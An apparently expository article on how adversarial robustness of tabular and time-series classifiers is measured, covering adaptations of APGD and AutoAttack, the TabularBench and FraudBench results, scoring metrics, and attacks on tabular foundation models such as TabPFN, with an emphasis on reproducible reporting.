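APGD scored 20 points lower in the ART library than in its original code. Under an $L_1$ budget the gap was wider, with 90.9% for the original and about 26% for ART. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of restarting the attack five times, which uses up the query limit before the search reaches smaller budgets. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the original APGD did badly, scoring 39.1% under $L_\infty$ against 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy loss and the AdvLib version used DLR loss.

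These scores are for the attacks' default settings, and tuning ART's version could improve its results. But many tabular papers also use the defaults, so "we ran APGD" is incomplete without the library, its version and the loss. A budget based on the value of each payment or loan would need a different epsilon for each input, and of the libraries tested, only AdvLib allows this in a fixed-budget attack.

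### Can AutoAttack run on tables and time series?

AutoAttack's settings are designed for images. Croce and Hein define the inputs as lying between 0 and 1, and their software is written for the same range. The APGD implementation in Torchattacks, another attack library, also documents this range and clips every value to it.

Z-scored features don't fit the range from 0 to 1, just as they don't fit the default bounds in SecML-Torch. If a feature has a normal distribution, only about 34% of its z-scores lie between 0 and 1, and the attack would move all the others to 0 or 1 before its first gradient step.

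Rescaling solves this. If every z-score lies between −5 and 5, the evaluator can give the attack

$$u = \frac{z + 5}{10}$$

and undo the formula in a layer in front of the model. A budget of 0.1 in z-scored space becomes 0.01 for $u$, and because every column has the same divisor, their relative budgets stay the same. The added layer can also clip each column to its own valid range.

The software is also designed for inputs with channels, a height and a width. Torchattacks adds a dimension to any batch that doesn't have this shape, so it would treat a whole table as one example. Reshaping each row into an image one pixel high avoids that. Square Attack is harder to adapt because it changes square patches of pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually related, as are neighbouring readings in a series, but the order of columns in a table is often arbitrary.

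The DLR loss needs at least three classes because it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Using the second-largest instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified row, leaving no gradient. The targeted version needs at least four classes, and it needs ten to target nine wrong classes. But every dataset in the two tabular benchmarks below has only two classes, as do many time-series tasks.

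Leaving DLR out costs less than it might seem. With two classes, let $m = f_y - f_{\text{other}}$ be the margin and $p$ the probability of the true class. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

Cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls, and its gradient always points in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. APGD therefore follows the same path whether the loss is cross-entropy or the margin, unless $1-p$ rounds to zero. Using the margin as the loss avoids this rounding problem.

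Targeting a particular wrong class is pointless when there is only one. For image models, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD as very effective but computationally demanding, and the untargeted versions as fast but weaker. With two classes, there is no such choice to make, but AutoAttack becomes less varied because its two versions of APGD become the same attack.

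None of these changes handles fixed fields, categories or rules between columns. For a time series, the evaluator can put the padding mask and normalisation in front of the network, as Fink and colleagues did at CERN. A table whose columns are linked by an instalment formula needs an attack that accounts for that formula.

### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *TabularBench*, provide such an attack together with the data and a leaderboard. They looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known rules between features, and found only five that qualified:

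| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | Predict unpaid loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

The attack is CAA, which runs ten iterations of CAPGD and then applies MOEVA to the rows on which CAPGD fails. It perturbs min-max-scaled features within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the same budget as in the group's earlier tests. The MOEVA stage lowers accuracy further. On URL, the VIME network's accuracy was 56.3% under CAPGD alone and 49.5% under CAA. For TabNet on LCLD, accuracy was 6.3% and 0.4%, respectively.

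The leaderboard covers more than 200 models, built from five architectures with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of synthetic training data. These are the results on two datasets without synthetic data, where AT stands for adversarial training:

| Model | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, attack | LCLD, attack after AT | URL, no attack | URL, attack | URL, attack after AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
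| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 12.1% | 93.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 11.0% | 91.8% |

Without adversarial training, the five networks' accuracies on LCLD are within about three points of each other before the attack and more than 50 points apart after it. Accuracy before the attack is therefore almost useless for predicting which network is robust.

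The accuracies after adversarial training need more care to interpret because they cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing pages or loans the model should reject. On URL, a model that flagged every address as phishing would score 100%. The adversarially trained TabNet has the best score there, 91.8%, but only 62.6% of the addresses it flags are phishing. Since half the addresses in the dataset are phishing, it must also flag about 59% of the legitimate ones. STG scores 90.0% and flags about 22% of legitimate addresses. On LCLD, the adversarially trained TabNet scores 0% even without an attack because it approves every loan.

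The malware results are also limited evidence of robustness, although every model kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, with or without adversarial training. Many of the features record which software functions a program imports. If these features are binary, adding or removing one import moves a row by 1, which is twice the budget, so the attack couldn't do either. The search may also have been too short for 24,222 features. Simonetto and colleagues suggest using the dataset to test future attacks.

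Ten iterations is a short run for CAPGD on any dataset. It takes its schedule for halving the step size from APGD, which AutoAttack runs for 100 iterations. In a ten-iteration run, CAPGD checks whether to halve the step size after steps 3 and 5 and then after nearly every step, so one unlucky step can halve it. However, Simonetto and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 iterations, and their best defended models stayed robust.

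They also measured how well the result of an unconstrained attack, which ignores the rules, predicts the result of one that obeys them. The two results were unrelated for models with ordinary training. With adversarial training and synthetic data, they rose together for three of the five architectures. Choosing a model or defence by its result under an unconstrained attack can therefore lead to the wrong choice. No kind of synthetic data was best for every combination of dataset and architecture. The simplest kind, which mixes half the features of one row with half of another from the same class, came first in 7 of the 20 combinations.

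### FraudBench: one model, four protocols

FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, measures this effect directly by changing only the protocol. It uses four datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Positive class | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| LCLD, Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan term |
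| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

Zeng and colleagues took a tenth of each dataset, used a fifth of that for testing, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The main attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on z-scored features, against a small neural network. They ran it under these protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every attacked row counts.
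- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but only rows that happen to obey the rules count.
- **Projected:** after each step, the program repairs the row. On LCLD it recalculates the instalment, and on the two payment datasets with category rules it restores valid categories.
- **Projected and masked:** the program also freezes the fields that an attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records.

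The score is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the model ranks positive cases above the others. A random ranking scores about the share of positives, which is 0.2 on LCLD. A feasible flip is a row that obeys all the rules and whose prediction changes.

| Dataset | Protocol | PR-AUC | Rows that obey the rules | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (0.308 before attack) | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
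| | Filtered | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| | Projected | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| | Projected and masked | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433 before attack) | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0% | 0.0 |
| | Filtered | 0.433 | 100% | 0.0 |
| | Projected | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| | Projected and masked | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (0.626 before attack) | Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0% | 0.0 |
| | Filtered | 0.626 | 100% | 0.0 |
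| | Projected | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| | Projected and masked | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

On LCLD, filtering leaves an average of 3.7 feasible flips, while projection with a mask finds 2,832.3 on the same model. The instalment formula explains most of the difference. An unconstrained attack changes the amount, rate and instalment separately, so the three almost never satisfy the formula by chance. Recalculating the instalment after each step ensures that they do, and lets later steps take into account how the new instalment affects the model.

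Freezing fields produced more feasible flips, even though it limits the attack's options, because it raised the feasible share and hardly changed the total. Zeng and colleagues report that 73.2% of the flips under projection were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in all. With the mask there were 2,832, all feasible. This is probably because freezing columns such as the numbers of open and total accounts stopped the attack from breaking the inequality between them.

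PR-AUC doesn't show any of this. A model that ranked every unpaid loan below every repaid one, the worst possible order, would score about 0.11 on LCLD. The three protocols with a PR-AUC of 0.105 are therefore all at the bottom of the scale, where PR-AUC can't distinguish between them. This supports Zeng and colleagues' advice to report feasible flips as well.

The repair happens after the program enforces the budget, so a recalculated instalment can end up more than 0.1 standard deviations from its original value. For most loans the excess should be small, because the instalment changes nearly in proportion to the loan amount.

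On IEEE-CIS the mask has the opposite effect, cutting feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3. The network relies on fields that the payment company computes internally, which the masked attack can't change. An attacker who can produce a valid row may still be unable to change the fields that matter, so a model can be safe from one attacker and exposed to another who controls more fields.

On Sparkov, a budget of 0.1 is too small to change a one-hot category, so the projection restores the original category after every step. PR-AUC rises from 0.005 without the projection to 0.440 with it, because most of the unconstrained damage came from fractional categories. A real fraudster could buy from a different kind of merchant, which the test doesn't include, so the 17 feasible flips could be far fewer than such a fraudster would achieve.

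### Rankings and defences under FraudBench

To compare kinds of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which works without gradients. They tested the neural network, XGBoost (a set of boosted decision trees), and an ensemble that averages these two with a logistic regression. The figures are PR-AUC under attack:

| Dataset and protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
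| IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS, filtered | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| LCLD, unconstrained | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| LCLD, filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| Sparkov, unconstrained | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 |
| Sparkov, filtered | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

Filtering reverses the order on IEEE-CIS and changes the winner on LCLD. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first while the other two swap places.

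The filtered ranking is a poor guide to robustness, though. The neural network's filtered scores are almost identical to its scores without an attack: 0.432 against 0.433, 0.305 against 0.308, and 0.625 against 0.626. Filtering removes nearly all the damage, so it mostly ranks the models by ordinary performance. The experiment shows that the protocol can change which model a bank would pick. It doesn't show which model would do best against an attacker who obeys the constraints, because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only in its unconstrained and filtered forms.

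The choice of attack can matter even more. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, about the same as random guessing. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest successful perturbation, so the comparison is fair only if its perturbations also stayed within the budget of 0.1.

For the defences, they used the projected and masked protocol, except on CCFD, which has no rules:

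| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules, but the gain was large only on LCLD. On IEEE-CIS, the improvement of 0.041 is about the size of the variation between seeds. The test was also easy because it used the same attack and budget as training, a practice Carlini and colleagues warn against. Testing with a second attack would show whether the gain on LCLD is real.

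Clipping extreme values never helped. The ensemble performed best only on CCFD, where the evidence is weakest. That result was measured on 2% of the dataset, about 5,700 payments, and only about ten of these are fraudulent, so a few fraudulent payments can decide the result.

The ensemble's score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is also hard to reconcile with its 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack, because an attacker with fewer options should do less damage. Either Square Attack missed many adversarial examples, or the two tests differ in some other way.

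### What a reproducible result has to state

Carlini and colleagues ask for every attack setting. For tables and series, a reader also needs the scaler, the rules and the treatment of invalid rows, since each of these can change a score as much as the attack does. The example describes an imaginary test of a loan model:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 random test rows from both classes, three training seeds |
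| Model | Weights and code released, two logits, accuracy without attack |
| Scaling | Z-scored with training statistics, standard deviation of each column listed |
| Budget | $L_\infty$, 0.1 in z-scored space, equal to 2,000 of income and 1.3 years of age |
| Valid values | Training minimum and maximum of each column, whole numbers rounded towards the original |
| Changeable fields | Income, loan amount, purpose and term |
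| Categories | Any listed value, at most two switches per row |
| Rules | Instalment recalculated after each step, all rules checked on the final row |
| Main attack | PGD, library and version, margin loss, 100 steps of $\epsilon/10$, five random starts, best valid point kept |
| Second attack | Gradient-free search, 5,000 queries per row, same limits |
| Score | Share of all 1,000 rows still correct after both attacks, with invalid rows counted as failed attacks |
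| Checks | Results with twice the steps, and at several budgets up to an unlimited one |

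## How is robustness compared across models?

Which of two models ranks as more robust can depend on how the evaluator scores the results, even if both face the same well-run attack within the same limits in a common reference space. Many published gaps in robustness between models are also small enough that a different set of test rows could reverse them.

### Scores built from the same distances

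The usual scores all come from the smallest successful change to each test row. Call it $\epsilon_i^*$ for row $i$, with $\epsilon_i^* = 0$ if the model is wrong without an attack. With $n$ test rows, robust accuracy at a budget of $\epsilon$ is

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \epsilon_i^* > \epsilon\}.$$

$R(0)$ is the clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy without an attack. Plotting $R(\epsilon)$ against $\epsilon$ gives the robustness curve, and the other scores follow from it:

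| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Area under the curve up to $\epsilon_{\max}$ | Average of $\min(\epsilon_i^*, \epsilon_{\max})$ |
| Median minimum distance | Median of $\epsilon_i^*$, where the curve falls through 50% |
| Success rate among rows first classified correctly | $(R(0) - R(\epsilon))/R(0)$ |
| Success rate over all rows, counting original errors | $1 - R(\epsilon)$ |

Suppose an attack cuts model A's accuracy from 90% to 60% and model B's from 80% to 58%.

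| Score | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 58% | A |
| Success rate among rows first classified correctly | 33.3% | 27.5% | B |
| Success rate over all rows, counting original errors | 40% | 42% | A |

Robust accuracy is better for choosing a model because it measures the share of all rows that the model classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate covers only the rows that the model classifies correctly without an attack, so a model can score better on it by misclassifying vulnerable rows from the start. If someone retrained A to misclassify exactly the 30% of rows that the attack flips, its clean accuracy would fall to 60% and its robust accuracy would stay at 60%. The attack success rate would drop from 33.3% to zero, even though the model would be no more accurate under attack.

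If attackers tamper with only a share $q$ of the inputs, the expected accuracy is $(1-q)R(0) + qR(\epsilon)$. By this measure, A is more accurate than B at every $q$. A is also more accurate than a model that falls only from 75% to 65% under attack, unless attackers tamper with more than three-quarters of the inputs.

### When the curves cross

A single budget can hide a crossing. Take two models tested on the same five rows, with these smallest successful changes:

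| Model | $\epsilon_i^*$ for the five rows |
|---|---|
| C | 0, 0.05, 0.06, 0.30, 0.40 |
| D | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 |

At a budget of 0.07, D has a robust accuracy of 100% and C has 40%. At 0.11, both have 40%. At 0.2, C still has 40% and D has 0%.

Which model has the larger area under its curve depends on where the curves stop. Up to a budget of 0.15, the area is 0.082 for C and 0.106 for D. Up to 0.4, it is 0.162 for C and still 0.106 for D. D has the larger median minimum distance, 0.10 against 0.06, but if the evaluator leaves out the row that C misclassified without an attack, C's median rises to 0.18, above D's. When curves cross, it is best to show them in full and choose the budget from what an attacker could plausibly do.

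Finding $\epsilon_i^*$ with a fixed-budget attack requires running the attack many times. In the Leiden University thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) started with the interval from 0 to 4 and halved it until it was narrower than 0.001, which takes 12 attacks per row. This method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, but PGD's success rate fell at some larger budgets on one of the thesis's synthetic datasets. If PGD fails in this way during the search, the resulting distance can be far too large.

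### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, compares four models on 11 datasets, three with categorical features and eight with only numerical ones. The models are logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers for tabular data, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark min-max scales numerical features and uses perturbation budgets from 0 to 1.

Its success rate counts original errors, so the curves start at different heights. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 63.7%, and its "success rate" is therefore about 36% before the attack has changed anything. A reported rate of 50% then means something different for each model:

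| Model | Clean accuracy on Higgs | Success rate at a budget of 0 | Correct rows flipped when the reported rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| Neural network | 72.3% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| FT-Transformer | 73.0% | 27.0% | 31.5% |

He and colleagues found that on the datasets with categories, the transformers needed larger budgets than the other two models to reach the same success rate, particularly on Adult. They suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates features to each other, may give some protection. The budgets at which PGD's success rate levelled off are less clear-cut:

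| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Higgs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The ordinary neural network's curve levelled off last on Adult, and logistic regression's did on Electricity. A curve can also level off early because the attack has stalled, so the budgets at which the curves level off don't rank the models either. This may have happened with FT-Transformer, where BIM kept failing at large budgets until the researchers shortened its steps. The claim that transformers are more robust on tabular data therefore needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

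The later comparisons used a common budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, the value at which the curves most often levelled off. On Higgs, all four models had already reached their worst performance at less than a quarter of that budget. A budget that large is unsuitable for ranking models, because differences in robustness show up only where the curves are still falling.

### Test rows and random seeds

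The breast-cancer test set in TabAttackBench has 114 rows, so each row accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Without an attack, logistic regression classifies 107 rows correctly (93.9%) and the neural network classifies 111 correctly (97.4%), a difference of four rows.

A robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ rows has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 50% on 114 rows, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% interval is about 41% to 59%. On the 200,000 rows of the Higgs test set, the 95% interval for the same accuracy extends about 0.2 points either side.

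Comparing the models row by row can narrow the interval. Suppose A survives the attack on 68 of the 114 rows and B on 57, a gap of 9.6 points. If each model had been tested on its own sample, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 23 points, and B could easily be the better model. On shared rows, only those where the models disagree matter. Let $b$ be the number that only A survives and $c$ the number that only B survives. The standard error of the gap is then

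$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 13$ and $c = 2$, the interval runs from about 3 to 16 points, so A is very probably ahead. With $b = 40$ and $c = 29$, the gap is the same, but the interval runs from about −5 to 24. Readers can do this calculation from a list of the rows each model still classified correctly under attack, but not from percentages alone.

These intervals cover only the choice of test rows. Training the same architecture from another seed gives a different model, and another split of the data changes both the training and the test rows. He et al. fixed a single seed for the split, which makes their work easy to repeat but doesn't show how much the rankings would change with a different split. Many papers repeat only the attack with new seeds, which measures variation from the attack's random choices. The resulting error bars are often tiny, and they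 don't show whether one architecture or training method beats another in general.

### Why clean accuracy has to be reported

Adversarial training gives the plainest cases of a good robustness score for a useless model. For the five networks in TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues also report what adversarial training did to accuracy without an attack. As before, the figures are recall, the share of the attacked class that the model recognises, and the attack is CAA. The last column follows from the two before it:

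| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training | Success rate after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, loans | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 4.9% |
| STG, loans | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 22.4% |
| TabNet, loans | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Undefined |
| TabNet, botnet traffic | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
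| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7% | 5.3% | 98.4% | 58.4% | 40.7% |

After adversarial training, attacks on the TabNet model for botnet traffic have a 0% success rate because the model recognises almost no botnet traffic even without an attack. The loan model approves every loan, so the attack cannot change its decisions. If a paper reported only that attack success fell from 100% to 0%, the figure would be accurate, but readers would not know that the model had stopped working.

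On unattacked intensive care data, TabNet's recall for patients who died rose from 79.7% to 98.4%. This may be because it predicted death for many survivors, much as the phishing detector flagged legitimate addresses.

Lowering the decision threshold can produce such gains on its own. Suppose four phishing pages have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and an attack can lower each by 0.25. Recall falls from 75% to 25% with a threshold of 0.5, but only from 100% to 75% with a threshold of 0.3. The network is the same in both cases, and the lower threshold that makes it appear more robust also causes more false alarms on legitimate pages. If an evaluation attacks only one class, a fair comparison requires setting each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on the other class.

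Overall accuracy after attacking both classes can also be misleading when one class is much larger. About 76% of the people in Adult are in the lower income class, so a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of about 76% at any budget. In jm1, a software defect dataset in TabAttackBench, about 80.7% of rows belong to the larger class, and the four models' clean accuracies lie between 80.7% and 81.1%. None is much more accurate than a model that always predicts the larger class, so comparing their robustness has little practical meaning. Reporting recall for each class before and after the attack would expose both kinds of model.

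### Models that read their training data

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To classify a row from a new table, the network takes the row together with labelled training rows, called the context, and predicts the label without changing its weights. Its output $h(x \mid C, \theta)$ therefore depends on the row $x$, the context $C$ and the weights $\theta$, as does the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow.

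Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked the second version of TabPFN and TabICL on three datasets. They used CAPGD and CAA, and the figures are again recall at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5:

| Model | Loans, clean | Loans, CAA | Phishing, clean | Phishing, CAA | Intensive care, clean | Intensive care, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
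| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 2.8% | 92.5% | 47.1% | 72.3% | 50.3% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 93.6% | 8.3% | 75.5% | 46.0% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 10.6% | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 9.1% | 79.7% | 5.5% |

STG is far more robust than both foundation models on every dataset. The foundation models beat all four of the other networks on loans, three of them on phishing and only TabNet on intensive care. Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones, which is true when they are compared with STG, the best specialised model, but not with a typical one.

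Which foundation model is more robust also depends on the attack. Under CAPGD alone, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy on phishing, the highest of the seven models, while TabPFNv2 kept 47.6%. Under CAA, TabICL fell below TabPFNv2. Adversarial examples made for RLN, a different network, reduced TabICL to 17.5%, slightly lower than CAA did by attacking TabICL directly. TabICL's 82.9% was therefore mostly due to the gradient search failing to find adversarial examples.

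Comparing such models with ordinary ones takes extra care because the context acts as part of the model. Djilani and colleagues propose a defence that replaces context rows with versions attacked by CAA and leaves the weights unchanged. It raised TabPFNv2's recall under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing. Two evaluations of TabPFNv2 with identical weights and a budget of 0.5 can therefore differ in recall by more than 40 points if their context rows differ.

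A reproducible comparison has to fix the following and report them:

- the context rows and their labels, including any rebalancing of the classes
- the scaler and other preprocessing fitted to those rows
- the number of passes that the model averages, and its version
- whether the attacker sees the context.

Djilani and colleagues used one pass instead of the default four and found no significant difference in clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack may still differ, since an attack tuned to one pass may not fool an average of four.

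The amount of data can also differ between models. The loan dataset has over a million rows, but the foundation models used at most 10,000. The researchers selected these rows from ten samples by validation performance. The specialised networks had the full training protocol, with 100 rounds of hyperparameter search. Some of the gap between STG and TabPFNv2 could come from this difference. Training STG on the same 10,000 rows would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

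Knowledge of the context matters a great deal on some tables. Djilani and colleagues attacked a copy of each model that had a different context and tried the results on the original:

| Model and dataset | Attacker has the exact context | Attacker has a new sample of the same data | Attacker has a tenth of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.2% | 32.6% | 46.0% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.1% | 27.9% | 43.4% |
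| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 40.3% | 50.4% |

On the loan data, an attacker who had to guess the context did much less damage. For TabPFNv2, the spread between repetitions also grew, from 0.4 points when the attacker had the exact context to 10.1 when the attacker used a new sample. Error bars from repeating the attack on one fixed context would not show this larger spread.

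A defence can look much stronger when it is tested with the same attack used in training. When its context rows were perturbed with CAPGD, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy on the phishing dataset under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, compared with 25.2% without the defence.

### TabPFN against linear models

Scholten compared TabPFN V2.0 with simpler models under plain FGSM and PGD, using z-scored numerical features and $L_\infty$ budgets. On five synthetic datasets with five features each, TabPFN resisted FGSM better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) at budgets above 0.5. PGD, with five steps and five restarts, had similar success rates against all three models.

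A comparison with small neural networks showed the same pattern more strongly. FGSM succeeded least often against TabPFN at large budgets, while PGD succeeded most often against it at budgets up to about 0.7. Each test set had only 25 rows, so a single row changed the success rate by four percentage points. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if TabPFN's gradient at the original row is a poor guide to where the loss rises.

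On the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, TabPFN appeared robust to PGD, even with 20 steps and 10 restarts, but was vulnerable to adversarial examples made for linear models. At a budget of 0.5, PGD flipped 24 of the 139 test rows that TabPFN had classified correctly, compared with 94 of 137 for logistic regression. When Scholten tested TabPFN on the adversarial examples made for the linear models, it misclassified 96.8% of those that had fooled logistic regression and 95.0% of those that had fooled the SVM.

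Converting these rates into robust accuracy over all 142 test rows puts the models on one scale:

| Budget | TabPFN, direct PGD | TabPFN, examples from the SVM | Logistic regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 68.3% | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 32.4% | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| 0.75 | 68.3% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

At a budget of 0.5, TabPFN's lead over logistic regression shrinks from 51 points to 2. The figures for the linear models are exact, because PGD's steps were long enough to reach the worst-case corner of the perturbation box. The figures for TabPFN are upper bounds, and combining the direct attack with both sets of transferred examples could lower them further. These tests therefore show that any advantage for TabPFN is small, but not which model is more robust.

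Transfer rates can't show which model is more robust, because they depend on how each set of adversarial examples was made. Scholten suggests that TabPFN may be less robust than the linear models, since examples made against the linear models nearly always fool TabPFN, while examples made against TabPFN fool the linear models less often. But the TabPFN examples came from an attack that mostly failed.

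The pattern recurred strongly on Spambase, a dataset of emails, but not on every dataset. On Spambase, TabPFN's robust accuracy was about 55% under FGSM at a budget of 0.5, but 17% on adversarial examples from logistic regression. On Ionosphere, a set of radar readings, only 45.5% of the examples from logistic regression fooled TabPFN at a budget of 0.25, and transfer worked about equally well in both directions. On Haberman, a small set of cancer-survival records, the attack on logistic regression succeeded on just one row at that budget, which is too few for its 100% transfer rate to be informative.

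Testing each model in a comparison on the adversarial examples made for the others takes little compute, since it needs only predictions. A row should then count as robust for a model only if the model correctly classifies every adversarial example made from that row, including those made for the other models.

### Rankings that change with more search

Rankings can also change at a fixed epsilon if the attack searches for longer. Simonetto and colleagues tested networks for botnet traffic against the CAA attack. With 100 iterations of CAA's search stage, TabTransformer and RLN looked about equally robust, at 95.3% and 94.0%. RLN fell below 40% with 200 iterations and to zero with 1,000, while TabTransformer remained robust. Extra iterations of the gradient stage had no effect.

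Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether a short attack can reveal which models will collapse under a longer one. Their "budget" is the number of PGD steps, with epsilon fixed. They tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top, on the same 994 photographs.

ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across all 42 networks, the share of images still classified correctly after 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so it did not predict that loss.

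A different quantity from the same short attack did much better. Let $M$ be the margin between the true class and its closest rival before the attack, $L$ the drop that the gradient predicts for a single full step, $D_1$ the drop that this step really achieves, and $D_k$ the largest drop found after also running $k$ steps of PGD. Huang and colleagues define

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}.$$

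The model survives if $\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k > 0$. The term $\rho_k$, called the drift, measures how much PGD gains over the single step.

In the toy example from the first section, the margin at distance $t$ is $0.3 - 16t + 160t^2$ and the budget is 0.1. The gradient predicts a drop of 1.6, but the full step produces none, and PGD produces a drop of 0.4 by stopping halfway. So $\lambda = 0.19$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho_k = 0.25$, and the sum is −0.06. The model still classifies the input correctly after the single step but misclassifies it after PGD.

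A network's median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss. A plausible explanation is that where a few steps already gain a lot over one step, more steps will probably gain more. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 networks and chose those with the highest drift, all 11 would be among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing by survival rate would find only 5 of the 17, about as many as choosing at random.

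Most of these networks had no adversarial training. Four adversarially trained ones did no worse with 200 attack steps than with 10, so the warning may matter less for models with a real defence. Huang and colleagues didn't test tabular or sequence data, where rounding, rules and fixed fields could make the gain from extra steps less predictable.

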